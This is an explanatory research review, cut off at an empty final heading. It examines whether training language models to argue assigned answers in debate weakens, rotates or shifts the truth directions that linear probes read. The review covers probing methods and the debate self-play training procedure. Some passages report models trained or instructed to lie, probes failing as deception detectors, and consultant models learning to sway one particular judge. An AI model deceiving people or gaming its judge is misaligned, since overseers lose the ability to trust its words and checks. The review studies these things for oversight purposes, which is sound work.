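# Whether training language models to argue assigned answers erodes their internal representation of truth

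## Truth directions, probes and the question about advocacy

Advocacy training is fine-tuning that rewards a language model for convincing a judge of an assigned answer, whether or not the answer is true. For example, a trainer might give the model a question with two candidate answers, assign it one at random, and reward it whenever it persuades the judge. Over thousands of training steps, the model earns its reward by defending a false answer on about half the questions. A researcher then gives the trained model plain factual statements outside any debate and records its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes them. The question is whether a very simple classifier can still be used to separate true statements from false ones based on these activations, as it could before the training.

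People want such classifiers partly to check models whose words they cannot trust. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives detecting deception as one reason to look inside a model, and the words of a model that argues whichever side it is assigned are especially uninformative. No one appears to have published a measurement of truth classifiers before and after advocacy training. The evidence therefore has to come from related experiments, and how far their results apply depends on what a truth classifier measures.

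### Activations, probes and a list of cities

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network processes each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector. This running total is the residual stream, and its values at a given token and layer are the activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so the activations for one token at one layer are a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

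A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as truth, from those activations alone, without using the text. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and classifies the statement as true if the total is high. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to guessing from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim she is thinking about.

Work on truth probes usually starts from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Critics had shown that one well-known set of earlier probes failed on statements containing "not", which suggested that the probes had learned to detect something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore wrote statements so simple that the models had almost certainly learned the facts. Their best-known dataset uses the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", with cities of more than 500,000 people in widely recognised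 countries. Each city gets one true statement and one false one, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Otherwise a probe could have scored well just by learning that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true.

To decide where in the model to look, they ran it on a prompt ending with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and stored the activations. They then pasted these, one position and layer at a time, into a run on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto". If a pasted activation pushed the model towards answering "TRUE", that position and layer influenced the answer. One cluster of influential activations was over the end of the statement and its full stop, so they used activations from there. In LLaMA-2-13B, they used the one at the full stop in layer 15.

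There are two common ways to fit a probe to the activations of true and false statements. The first subtracts the average activation of the false statements, μ⁻, from that of the true ones, μ⁺, to get the direction θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The second, logistic regression, fits weights w to bring σ(w · h) close to 1 when h comes from a true statement and close to 0 when it comes from a false one, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both methods produce a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

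The two methods can return quite different directions from the same data. If another feature's direction partly overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference. The tilted probe may classify just as well, but it no longer points along the truth direction. Comparing the angle of a truth direction before and after training therefore requires fitting it with the same method both times.

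A standard score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 is also informative, because it means the probe ranks almost everything backwards. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted logistic probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 1,116 city statements and tested them on 478 others. The probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", however, the same probes scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. The probes in those layers were presumably detecting something like whether the city and the country go together, which matches truth only when the statement isn't negated. By the middle layers, the city probes handled negations as well.

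Marks and Tegmark also tested whether truth probes might be detecting plausibility instead. They fitted probes to text with likely and unlikely endings, and those probes did worse than chance on datasets where the true statements are the improbable ones. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes fitted to comparisons of numbers separated true from false translations of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy, so the direction isn't specific to one topic. They acknowledge that it might still track whether a statement is commonly believed or verifiable, because for simple, uncontroversial facts these coincide with being true.

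In later work, Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" in front of each statement without training the model further. In the early and middle layers, the new truth directions for simple factual recall were almost at right angles to the old ones. A before-and-after study of advocacy training that changed the layer or the wording between measurements would find that the truth direction had moved, whether or not the training had any effect.

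### Decoding, use and belief

A high AUROC shows that the information is present in a form a linear classifier can detect. Claims that the model uses the information, or that it believes the statement, each need separate evidence.

Evidence about use comes from interventions. Marks and Tegmark took directions fitted to one set of statements and added them to the activations of false Spanish translations while the model was labelling each translation "TRUE" or "FALSE". They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means the push did nothing and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labels real truths. They also ran the experiment in reverse, subtracting the direction from true statements. The results for LLaMA-2-13B:

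| Statements used to fit the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
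| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two methods classify the Spanish statements about equally well, yet one direction moves the model's answers several times as far as the other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this gap nearly closes for the city statements. More surprisingly, the direction in the last row, which was fitted to plausible and implausible text, also moves the answers a long way, even though it makes a poor truth probe overall. The authors suspect this is because truth and probability happen to correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish set. In any case, how well a direction decodes truth is a weak guide to how much the model's output depends on it.

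A direction can also predict truth well without steering the model towards it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) extracted a single direction that separated true from false with at least 85% accuracy in every domain tested, from logic and fiction to lies told to please a user. They then steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how strongly it favoured right answers over wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. Steering along the general direction weakened this preference, while steering along directions specific to one domain mostly strengthened it. Both effects were small, and the general direction also reflects variation from the flattery cases, which factual questions don't test. The researchers suggest that a general direction may be a blend of narrower ones, and that the model uses only the narrower ones. If so, advocacy training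 could change what the model relies on while a probe based on the general direction remains as accurate as before.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) provide some of the best evidence that a truth direction feeds into later computation. They gave models a premise followed by a hypothesis that the premise supports or contradicts. In Llama-2-13B, they moved the premise towards "false" along the direction and used the probe to measure how the hypothesis shifted. Supported hypotheses moved towards "false" and contradicted ones towards "true", as expected if the model uses the premise's position to assess the hypothesis. The largest shift was about ten percentage points, so the direction is at most one channel among several. Because they measured the effect with the probe, the experiment doesn't show how much it changes what the model writes.

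The same experiments suggest caution about where to apply a probe. On Llama-2-7B, replacing the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters often shifted the output of probes fitted to statements without premises about as much as the real premise had. In the later layers of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the instruction-tuned version was also more inclined than the base version to treat whatever the context asserted as true. Debate transcripts consist mostly of assertions, so a probe applied in the middle of an argument will respond partly to what the speeches claim. A low score there could mean that the context has shifted the probe's output while the model's handling of statements presented without context is unchanged.

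A model's answer can differ from a probe's reading of its internal state without the model lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with direct answers in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both very old models by now, on three sets of questions. Probes were more accurate every time, by under one percentage point for GPT-J on yes-or-no search questions and by over twenty on a set of factual claims called CREAK (71.0% against 50.4%). Most of the disagreements did not suggest lying. Often the model gave a confident wrong answer where the probe was unsure, or the two were good at different questions, so that averaging them beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong were common only on CREAK, which also had many outright probe errors.

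An advocacy-trained model will assert false answers when its assignment calls for them. This adds another gap between what the model says and what it represents as true, but the gap is intended and is not evidence either way about whether the truth direction has changed. Liu and colleagues also point out that neither the success nor the failure of a probe establishes whether the model uses the feature. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) provides a more recent example of a successful probe that left this question open. The probe could decode the fine-tuned models' beliefs from the middle layers onward, but errors in the decoded belief did not predict errors in the models' behavior. The researchers concluded that their probes could not settle whether the belief was causally involved.

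A representation must meet further requirements to count as belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four, all matters of degree: accuracy, coherence (a statement and its negation should not both be represented as true), uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. A good AUROC on city statements is evidence of accuracy. The early-layer probes whose classifications reversed on statements containing "not" would fail the coherence requirement.

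Other researchers define belief by a model's behaviour rather than its internals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains, including kidney disease screening. They then tested whether a single number inferred for each case could predict held-out answers. For the most capable models, it ranked those answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time. They argue that this makes belief a useful description, but do not settle whether the models really have beliefs. Training could change belief in this sense without changing the truth direction, or the reverse.

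A model with an assigned side poses a further difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) stresses that context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and that an observer can hardly tell a changed belief from a role the model is playing. An advocate is playing a role more or less by definition. It is therefore safer to ask about the truth direction, specifically whether truth can still be decoded and, separately, whether the model still uses it.

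### Fine-tuning, with and without a probe in the loop

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is the training that follows, and advocacy training can use any of the common kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, trainers supply example replies and adjust the model's weights to make those replies more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a copy of the model from before DPO. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable.

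Low-rank adapters (LoRA) can carry out any of these with less memory than training all the weights. The trainer freezes each original weight matrix W and learns only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model runs on W + BA. Because a truth direction is a single direction, even a rank-one correction, the smallest possible, can cancel one matrix's entire output along it.

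None of these methods examines activations unless a trainer adds that step, for instance by lowering the reward whenever a truth probe flags a reply as false. Such a penalty is a form of probe pressure, meaning any training signal that depends on a probe's output, and it gives the model an incentive to change the activations the probe reads. Advocacy training as described here has no probe pressure, because the reward comes from a judge that reads only text. Any damage to the truth direction would therefore be incidental erosion, a side effect of training that never targeted it. The term applies whether true and false statements become harder to separate or the direction merely rotates.

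One account of how truth directions arise suggests that such damage is possible. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later, it began to separate true from false along a line, because doing so helped it predict what came next. If large models acquire their truth directions in a similar way, those directions exist because they helped with prediction during pre-training. Training on a judge's verdict rewards persuasion, so an advocate assigned a false answer gets no direct reward for keeping true and false apart. It may get an indirect one, since an advocate that can tell where its case is weak should be better at avoiding those weaknesses.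 Experiments are needed to determine which effect dominates over thousands of training steps.

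## What would count as erosion: weakening, rotation and shifted thresholds

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe to a model, puts the model through advocacy training, and finds that the probe now makes more mistakes. The training may have pushed the model's representations of true and false statements closer together. It may instead have rotated the direction along which they separate, or shifted all the activations by the same amount, so that the probe's cut-off falls in the wrong place. Only the first of these changes removes information that a linear probe could read.

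Most of the diagnosis comes from comparing two probes. The frozen probe is the original, applied unchanged to the trained model. The refitted probe comes from repeating the whole fitting procedure on the trained model's activations.

### Weakening, rotation and offset shift

A probe with weights w gives a statement with activations h the score w · h. As before, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of true and false statements. If the scores within each class have standard deviation s, the separation along w is

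d(w) = w · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / s

This is the distance between the average true score and the average false score, counted in standard deviations.

Weakening is a fall in the largest separation that any choice of w can achieve. It shows up as a lower AUROC when a refitted probe is tested on held-out statements. Holding statements out is essential because, in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate a thousand statements perfectly into two groups, even if the groups were assigned at random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that flexible probes can exploit noise.

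Rotation is a change in the angle of the truth direction. If θ is the old direction and θ′ the new one, the angle φ between them satisfies

cos φ = θ · θ′ / (|θ| |θ′|)

A cosine of 1 means the direction has not turned, and 0 means it has turned by a right angle. In a pure rotation, a frozen probe loses accuracy, but refitting it restores the accuracy.

An offset shift moves all activations by the same vector. This changes all of a probe's scores by the same amount, so the ranking of statements and the AUROC of both probes stay the same. But accuracy falls at the old threshold, the score above which the original probe classified a statement as true.

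The length of μ⁺ − μ⁻ is a simpler but less reliable measure of weakening because it ignores the spread. If training doubled all activations, the vector would double in length, but the classes would overlap exactly as much as before. Length and angle also respond to things other than training. Adarsh (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured both in four models and found that adding context to a statement changed the angle of the truth vector and generally made it longer.

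### A worked example

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) derives two formulas that turn these definitions into numbers. The derivation is for probes that detect harmful requests, but it works for any two classes.

Assume that the scores in each class follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with standard deviation 1, and that the two averages lie d apart. Draw one true and one false statement at random. The difference between their scores is also Gaussian, with average d and standard deviation √2, because the variances add. The probe ranks the pair correctly whenever this difference is positive, so

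AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With d = 3, this gives 0.983.

Suppose the truth direction rotates by an angle φ while the probe stays fixed. If the two clouds of activations are spread equally in every direction, projecting them onto the old direction shrinks the distance between their averages to d cos φ but doesn't change their spread. The frozen probe's AUROC therefore becomes Φ(d cos φ/√2).

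The table starts from d = 3 with the threshold halfway between the classes. Rotation and weakening leave that halfway point where it was.

| Change | Cosine | Frozen AUROC | Refitted AUROC | Accuracy at old threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 93% |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.87 | 0.967 | 0.983 | 90% |
| Rotation by about 55° | 0.58 | 0.891 | 0.983 | 81% |
| Separation halved | 1 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 77% |
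| Both classes shifted up by 1.5 standard deviations | 1 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 75% |

A 30-degree rotation lowers the frozen probe's AUROC by less than 0.02, and the probe is still fairly good after a rotation of about 55 degrees, a cosine of 0.58. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports that cosine for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

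The shift in the last row lowers accuracy the most but doesn't change AUROC. Before the shift, each class average was 1.5 standard deviations from the threshold, on the correct side. The shift puts the average falsehood exactly on the threshold, so half of all falsehoods are classified as true.

A frozen probe alone can't distinguish weakening from rotation. Rotating the truth direction by 60 degrees halves the separation along the probe's original direction, so the frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.856 and an accuracy of 77%, the same as if the separation itself had halved. Refitting the probe distinguishes the two cases, because the refitted AUROC is 0.983 after the rotation and 0.856 after the weakening. If the direction rotated by more than 90 degrees, the frozen AUROC would drop below 0.5 even though true and false statements were still as separable as before.

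The cosine rule is only a reference point, because real activations don't form round clouds. When Tsatsos applied frozen probes to distilled models (fine-tuned on text from a stronger model), the probes kept 88 to 98% of the available separation, compared with the 82 to 86% expected from the measured angles. One likely reason is that movement perpendicular to a probe's weights doesn't change its score, and part of the rotation may have been perpendicular.

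The same experiments also show something close to an offset shift. At their default threshold, the original probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Applied unchanged to the distilled models, they flagged 38 to 68%, but their AUROC against toxic requests from the same benchmark changed by at most about 0.04. Someone who looked only at the false alarms would have concluded that distillation had damaged the representation.

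Formatting can have a similar effect. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a probe to plain statements and applied it to statements inside a chat template, the fixed markup that separates a user's turns from the model's. In the late layer they used, the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.92, but the scores had shifted, so they reported differences between groups of statements rather than raw scores. In layers 24 to 30 of the same model, the probe fell to chance, so a change of format can do more than shift the scores.

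### When only some falsehoods move

Advocacy training could leave the truth direction intact for most statements but move the particular falsehoods the model argued for close to the true statements. Overall AUROC would barely change. In the worked example, if one falsehood in twenty moved to the average position of the truths, AUROC would fall only from 0.983 to 0.959. If the test set contained only city statements that the model never debated, AUROC wouldn't fall at all.

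Calibrated lift is a measure designed for this case. Sturgeon and colleagues rescale a probe's scores so that false reference statements average 0 and true ones average 1. If S(x) is the probe's score for statement x, and F and T are the average scores of the false and true reference statements, the calibrated score is

c(x) = (S(x) − F) / (T − F)

The lift of a group of falsehoods is their average calibrated score after training minus their average before.

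The result depends on whether it uses the old scale or one refitted to the trained model. On the old scale, with the frozen probe and the old F and T, the average falsehood in the worked example rises by 0.25 when the separation halves and by 0.50 when both classes shift. The truths distinguish the two cases, because they fall by 0.25 in the first and rise by 0.50 in the second. On the refitted scale, both changes disappear because the average reference falsehood sits at 0 by definition, so a falsehood shows a lift only if it has moved relative to the others.

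Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical figures such as Darwin and compared two kinds of false statements, to test whether a lift in probe scores is specific to certain falsehoods. "Era-believed" statements are ones the figure would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". "Era-false" statements are on matching topics, but the figure would have known they were wrong. If the probe tracks only truth, its scores for both kinds should shift equally.

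Even this comparison depends on the choice of scale, so reporting only one result could mislead readers about how much had changed. In a Llama model put through a more intensive form of character training, the gap between the two kinds of falsehood was 0.04 with the old probe and old reference averages, 0.39 with the old direction and new averages, and 0.20 with a refitted probe and new averages. The researchers conclude that the 0.04 reading came from calibration and that the statements had moved along the original truth direction.

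Advocacy training with random assignment naturally allows this comparison, because chance decides which false answers the model defends. The false answers to the other questions form an imperfect control group, since the model may have argued against them in training. A gap between the groups could then mean that the model came to represent the defended answers as more true or the attacked ones as less true. Comparing both groups with false answers to questions left out of training would show which happened.

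Such a lift is better described as a changed opinion than as erosion, provided that the model also treats the statement as true elsewhere. Incidental erosion, as defined here, is a loss or movement of the truth direction. In this case the direction is intact, and some statements have moved along it.

Sturgeon and colleagues test this by presenting the false claim as something the model has said, then either challenging it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asking a question whose answer depends on it. They use "belief" only as shorthand for the combination of probe scores and behaviour on these tests. A rise in probe scores without any such behaviour could mean the probe is responding to something else, such as how familiar the sentence has become.

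If a rotation stops a probe from working as a lie detector, training a new probe can fix the problem. A new probe can't fix a change in which claims the model represents as true, because the probe may already be reading the model accurately even when those claims are false.

The combinations of readings suggest the following diagnoses:

| Frozen AUROC | Refitted AUROC | Other readings | Diagnosis | Repair |
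| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls | Falls as far | Cosine stays high | Weakening | None with a linear probe |
| Falls | Holds | Cosine falls | Rotation | Refit the probe |
| Falls | Falls, but less far | Cosine falls | Weakening and rotation together | Refitting recovers part |
| Holds | Holds | Cosine falls | Rotation that the old probe's score barely registers | None needed |
| Holds | Holds | Accuracy at the old threshold falls; truths and falsehoods lift equally | Offset shift | Reset the threshold |
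| Holds | Holds | Defended falsehoods lift, matched ones don't | Possible change of opinion | None; test the model's behaviour |
| Holds | Holds | Interventions on truth no longer affect answers | Truth still readable but less used | None; the probe can't show it |

### What refitting changes

The table applies only if the refitted probe still detects truth, which isn't guaranteed. When a researcher refits a probe, both the activations and the classifier change, so either could change the score.

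In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave a Llama model a secret digit, 0 or 1, and instructed it to report the digit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu tried 14 wordings of the instructions without changing the model's weights. A single frozen probe, fitted under one reference wording, ranked conversations with rivals by the true digit with AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000. Probes refitted for each wording on conversations with allies had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the same rival conversations, which on their own would look like a representation that flips with the wording.

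With one of the wordings, both probes scored perfectly on new ally conversations, but with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The refitted probe was trained on ally conversations, where the true digit is always the answer the instructions call for, so neither training nor validation on such conversations could show which of the two it was detecting.

A frozen probe can also fail when the task changes. Jayabahu also fitted a direction on prompts that state the digit, then applied it to prompts where the model has to work the digit out by comparing two quantities. The frozen direction scored as low as 0.282, while probes refitted to the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. The recommendation is to report a frozen probe alongside refitted ones before interpreting any difference as a change in the representation.

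A fuller design varies the model and the probe separately. Sturgeon and colleagues scored 14,400 statements with every combination of original or fine-tuned model and original or refitted probe, for 30 characters. Switching to the fine-tuned model lowered the average raw score by 0.32. Switching to the refitted probe lowered it by 0.40, although the two probes pointed in almost the same direction. Comparing the original model and probe with the fine-tuned model and refitted probe would have mixed these effects, and more than half the drop would have come from the probe.

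### Why a rotation needs control directions

The coordinates inside a network are partly arbitrary. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that networks performing equivalent computations can differ at the final readout by an affine change of coordinates, which replaces the activations h with Ah + b for some matrix A and vector b. If the output weights change to compensate, the truth direction can turn and the offset can move without changing any answer. The proof covers only the last step of the network, but it shows why a change in the truth direction's angle isn't enough to establish damage.

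Fine-tuning may also turn most directions by a similar amount. To check for this, Tsatsos built 38 control directions the same way as the direction for harmful requests, but from labels unrelated to harm. Thirty-five of the labels divided the prompts arbitrarily. The other three recorded whether the prompt starts with the word "How", whether it has a capital letter in any later word, and whether it is longer than the median.

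Distillation rotated the harmfulness direction by 30 to 35 degrees. In three model families, it rotated this direction slightly more than the direction for any of the arbitrary groupings, and in the fourth, slightly less than all of them, but the differences in cosine were only about 0.01. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the harmfulness direction in every family. Without these controls, the rotation would have looked like a specific effect on how the models represent harm.

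Suitable controls for a truth direction might be the directions for whether a statement is long and whether it mentions a European city. If advocacy training rotated the truth direction by 40 degrees and the controls by 38, there would be little reason to think that arguing for falsehoods had affected truth in particular. If the truth direction rotated much more than the controls, that would be more interesting, but it wouldn't show why. To identify the cause, the best comparison is a second model trained for just as long to argue only for true answers.

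Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a truth direction with a cosine of 0.58 to the original is still closely related to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that equally accurate probes can point in different directions, so even two probes of the same model can have a cosine below 1. Weakening can also lower the cosine without any rotation, because a smaller gap between the class averages makes the direction harder to estimate and the result noisier.

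Scale also affects the cosine, because a few coordinates in the residual stream have enormous values and dominate any cosine computed on raw activations. In one of Tsatsos's models, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were used. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the original model gave a stable 0.82.

### Readable but no longer used

A refitted probe can still detect truth accurately in a model that has stopped using that information. Activations at layer 15, for instance, depend only on the text and on the weights up to that layer. If training changed only later layers, every probe at layer 15 would score exactly as before, even if those later layers no longer used the information. Advocacy training would usually change all the layers, but a judge's verdict still provides no direct incentive to erase information that later layers don't use.

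*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a mismatch between what probes could read and what affected the answer in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the activations for the parts of the image containing the objects, but replacing those activations no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count.

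The way a researcher fits the probe can make the mismatch worse. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studied probes fitted without regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights. In a small transformer, these probes decoded their target, but interventions on the directions they found failed, even when the training data included every possible input. The paper suggests choosing the strength of the penalty by how well interventions work rather than by the probe's accuracy.

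The most direct evidence about truth itself comes from Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to label factual statements true or false, and instructed it to answer incorrectly. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of component features, they ranked the features by how closely they align with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

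They then deleted features and counted how many answers changed. Deleting features that appeared on both lists changed 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only ones, so the split is less clean than it first appeared. Still, the probe-only features had by far the larger effect on the probe's own reading. Advocacy training could therefore alter probe-only features and ruin a frozen probe while barely changing the model's answers, or alter shared features and change the answers while barely affecting the probe.

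Detecting whether training makes a model use its representation of truth less requires running the same intervention before and after training, and the kind of intervention matters. Jayabahu took a model trained by reward to lie to rivals and added to its activations a direction from which the secret digit could be read perfectly. At the strengths tested, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. But adding the same direction in every conversation mainly tests whether it biases the model towards one answer. Replacing activations with those from a matching prompt with the opposite truth value, as Marks and Tegmark did with statements about Toronto and Chicago, comes closer to testing whether the model still uses the difference between true and false.

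## How models are trained to win arguments for assigned answers

Advocacy training comes mostly from research on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of a model defend rival answers to a question, and a judge who couldn't settle the question alone decides which answer is right. The proposal rests on the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that a contest between strong debaters leads the judge to the truth. One debater has to defend the wrong answer, and researchers reward the model for defending it well.

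The best-documented example is *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). Its model has eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but the paper gives the full training procedure, so readers can work out what the training rewards.

### Stories, speeches and a judge who can't read the story

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about short stories, some more than 10,000 tokens long. For each question, Arnesen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the wrong answer that human annotators had marked as the best distractor. For one question, the debaters argue over whether a family is travelling together as missionaries to settle new planets or in the hope of making money. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers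 and the speeches, in which each quotation is marked to show whether it appears in the story.

Each debate has two rounds. Both debaters write an opening speech without seeing the other's, then write a second speech after reading both openings. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, picks a winner and gives its confidence. In consultancy, one model writes both speeches with no opponent, and it defends the right answer half the time. Fine-tuning the judge matters most in consultancy, because the original GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time.

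Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate debate speeches. Arnesen and colleagues used supervised learning to fine-tune a long-context version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,574 speeches by humans and GPT-4-Turbo. They mixed in 1,716 ordinary instruction-following examples so that the model wouldn't lose its general abilities.

The second stage uses a modified form of DPO in which each pair contains two speeches by the same debater for the same answer. The debater writes two openings and then two second speeches for each opening, which gives four debates and three pairs. A second speech is scored by the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer, and an opening by the average of that confidence over the two debates that follow from it. Doing this for both sides of 1,252 questions gives 7,512 pairs. Arnesen and colleagues collected pairs twice, the second time with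 the partly trained model, and then trained the final model on all of them, starting again from the model produced by the imitation stage.

One pass through 15,024 pairs in batches of 32 takes about 470 updates, compared with the thousands that people worried about erosion usually have in mind. The imitation stage takes about 540 updates, but at a learning rate at least twenty times higher. Much of the change in the weights could therefore come from imitating speeches, about half of which presumably defend wrong answers, before the model is rewarded for winning. A study that fitted its first truth probe after the imitation stage would miss any damage done during that stage.

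### What a single update rewards

Let C₀ and C₁ be the judge's confidence in the debater's assigned answer after speeches y₀ and y₁. The method turns them into a target, the probability with which the model should prefer y₀ to y₁:

P = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁))

Here σ is the same squashing function as in logistic regression, and γ sets how strongly a difference in confidence counts. The model's own preference is

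P_θ = σ(β[log(π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁))])

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes speech y in response to the prompt, π_ref(y) is the same probability for a frozen reference copy, and β, set to 0.5, controls how far the model may move from that copy. Training reduces the cross-entropy between P and P_θ, a measure of mismatch that is smallest when the two are equal. A small extra term makes the better speech more probable.

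Suppose two speeches for the same answer receive confidences of 0.8 and 0.6. With γ = 10, the target is σ(10 × 0.2) = σ(2), or about 0.88. At the start, the model is identical to the reference copy, so its preference is 0.5 and the update makes the first speech more probable relative to the second. Ignoring the extra term, this continues until β times the difference in log-ratios reaches 2. With β = 0.5, the difference must reach 4, which multiplies the initial odds of the first speech against the second by e⁴, or about 55.

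| Training | γ | Target preference | Growth in odds at which the push stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 7 | 0.80 | 16 times |
| Consultancy | 10 | 0.88 | 55 times |
| Standard DPO | none | 1 | never stops |

This calculation does not use the true answer, so swapping the labels in the answer key would leave the update unchanged.

The judge is right more often than not and so tends to give higher confidence to speeches for the right answer. But both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, so any advantage that the right answer gives to all its speeches cancels out. If speeches for the right answer earn 0.8 and 0.6 and speeches for the wrong one earn 0.5 and 0.3, the difference is 0.2 in both cases, and the training target is the same. The target depends only on what makes one speech more convincing than another for the same answer, which may or may not be related to truth.

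The cancellation was less complete in an earlier experiment. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), a version of Claude 2 wrote one argument for each answer to a QuALITY question. Each argument's reward was the judge's score (logit) for its answer minus the score for the other answer, so it was positive for the winning argument and negative for the losing one. Because the judge was right about three times in four, arguments for right answers received higher rewards on average. In some runs the judge was also trained on the answer key, which tied the reward more closely to truth.

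The algorithm in that experiment, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually also trains a predictor of the model's reward and reinforces only arguments that earn more than predicted. This removes most of the advantage of being assigned the right answer. But if the predictor shares layers with the debater, as it often does, training it might help preserve truth information in those layers, because predicting the reward well requires some information about whether the assigned answer is right. Two algorithms that reward the same wins could therefore affect a truth direction differently.

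### Why judges improved with debaters but not with consultants

On 433 held-out questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters from the imitation stage (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultancy training also made the model more persuasive. The judge sided with it in about half of cases, up from 36%, but became no more accurate. Radhakrishnan had found no strong relation between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy.

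Quotation probably explains part of why training that ignores the true answer can help a judge find it. The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than those of the debater from the imitation stage. A story usually offers better quotations for the right answer than for the wrong one, so a judge who sees more quotations should do better. The consultant's quoting instead fell by 70%, although this trend was noisy, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated the first.

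The consultants also seem to have learned what worked on one particular judge. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced that judge with an ordinary GPT-4o, the correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants.

The 4-point gain reflects a change in the speeches, not necessarily in the debater's internal representation of the right answer. By quoting more, a debater could produce more informative speeches even if that representation stayed the same or got slightly worse.

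Rewarding a model for winning arguments could plausibly have one of three effects on its internal representation of truth. The model may keep the representation because it helps to win arguments. The representation may drift because the reward neither protects nor penalises it. Or training may suppress it because knowing that a case is false makes it harder to argue confidently.

### Truth as an aid to persuasion

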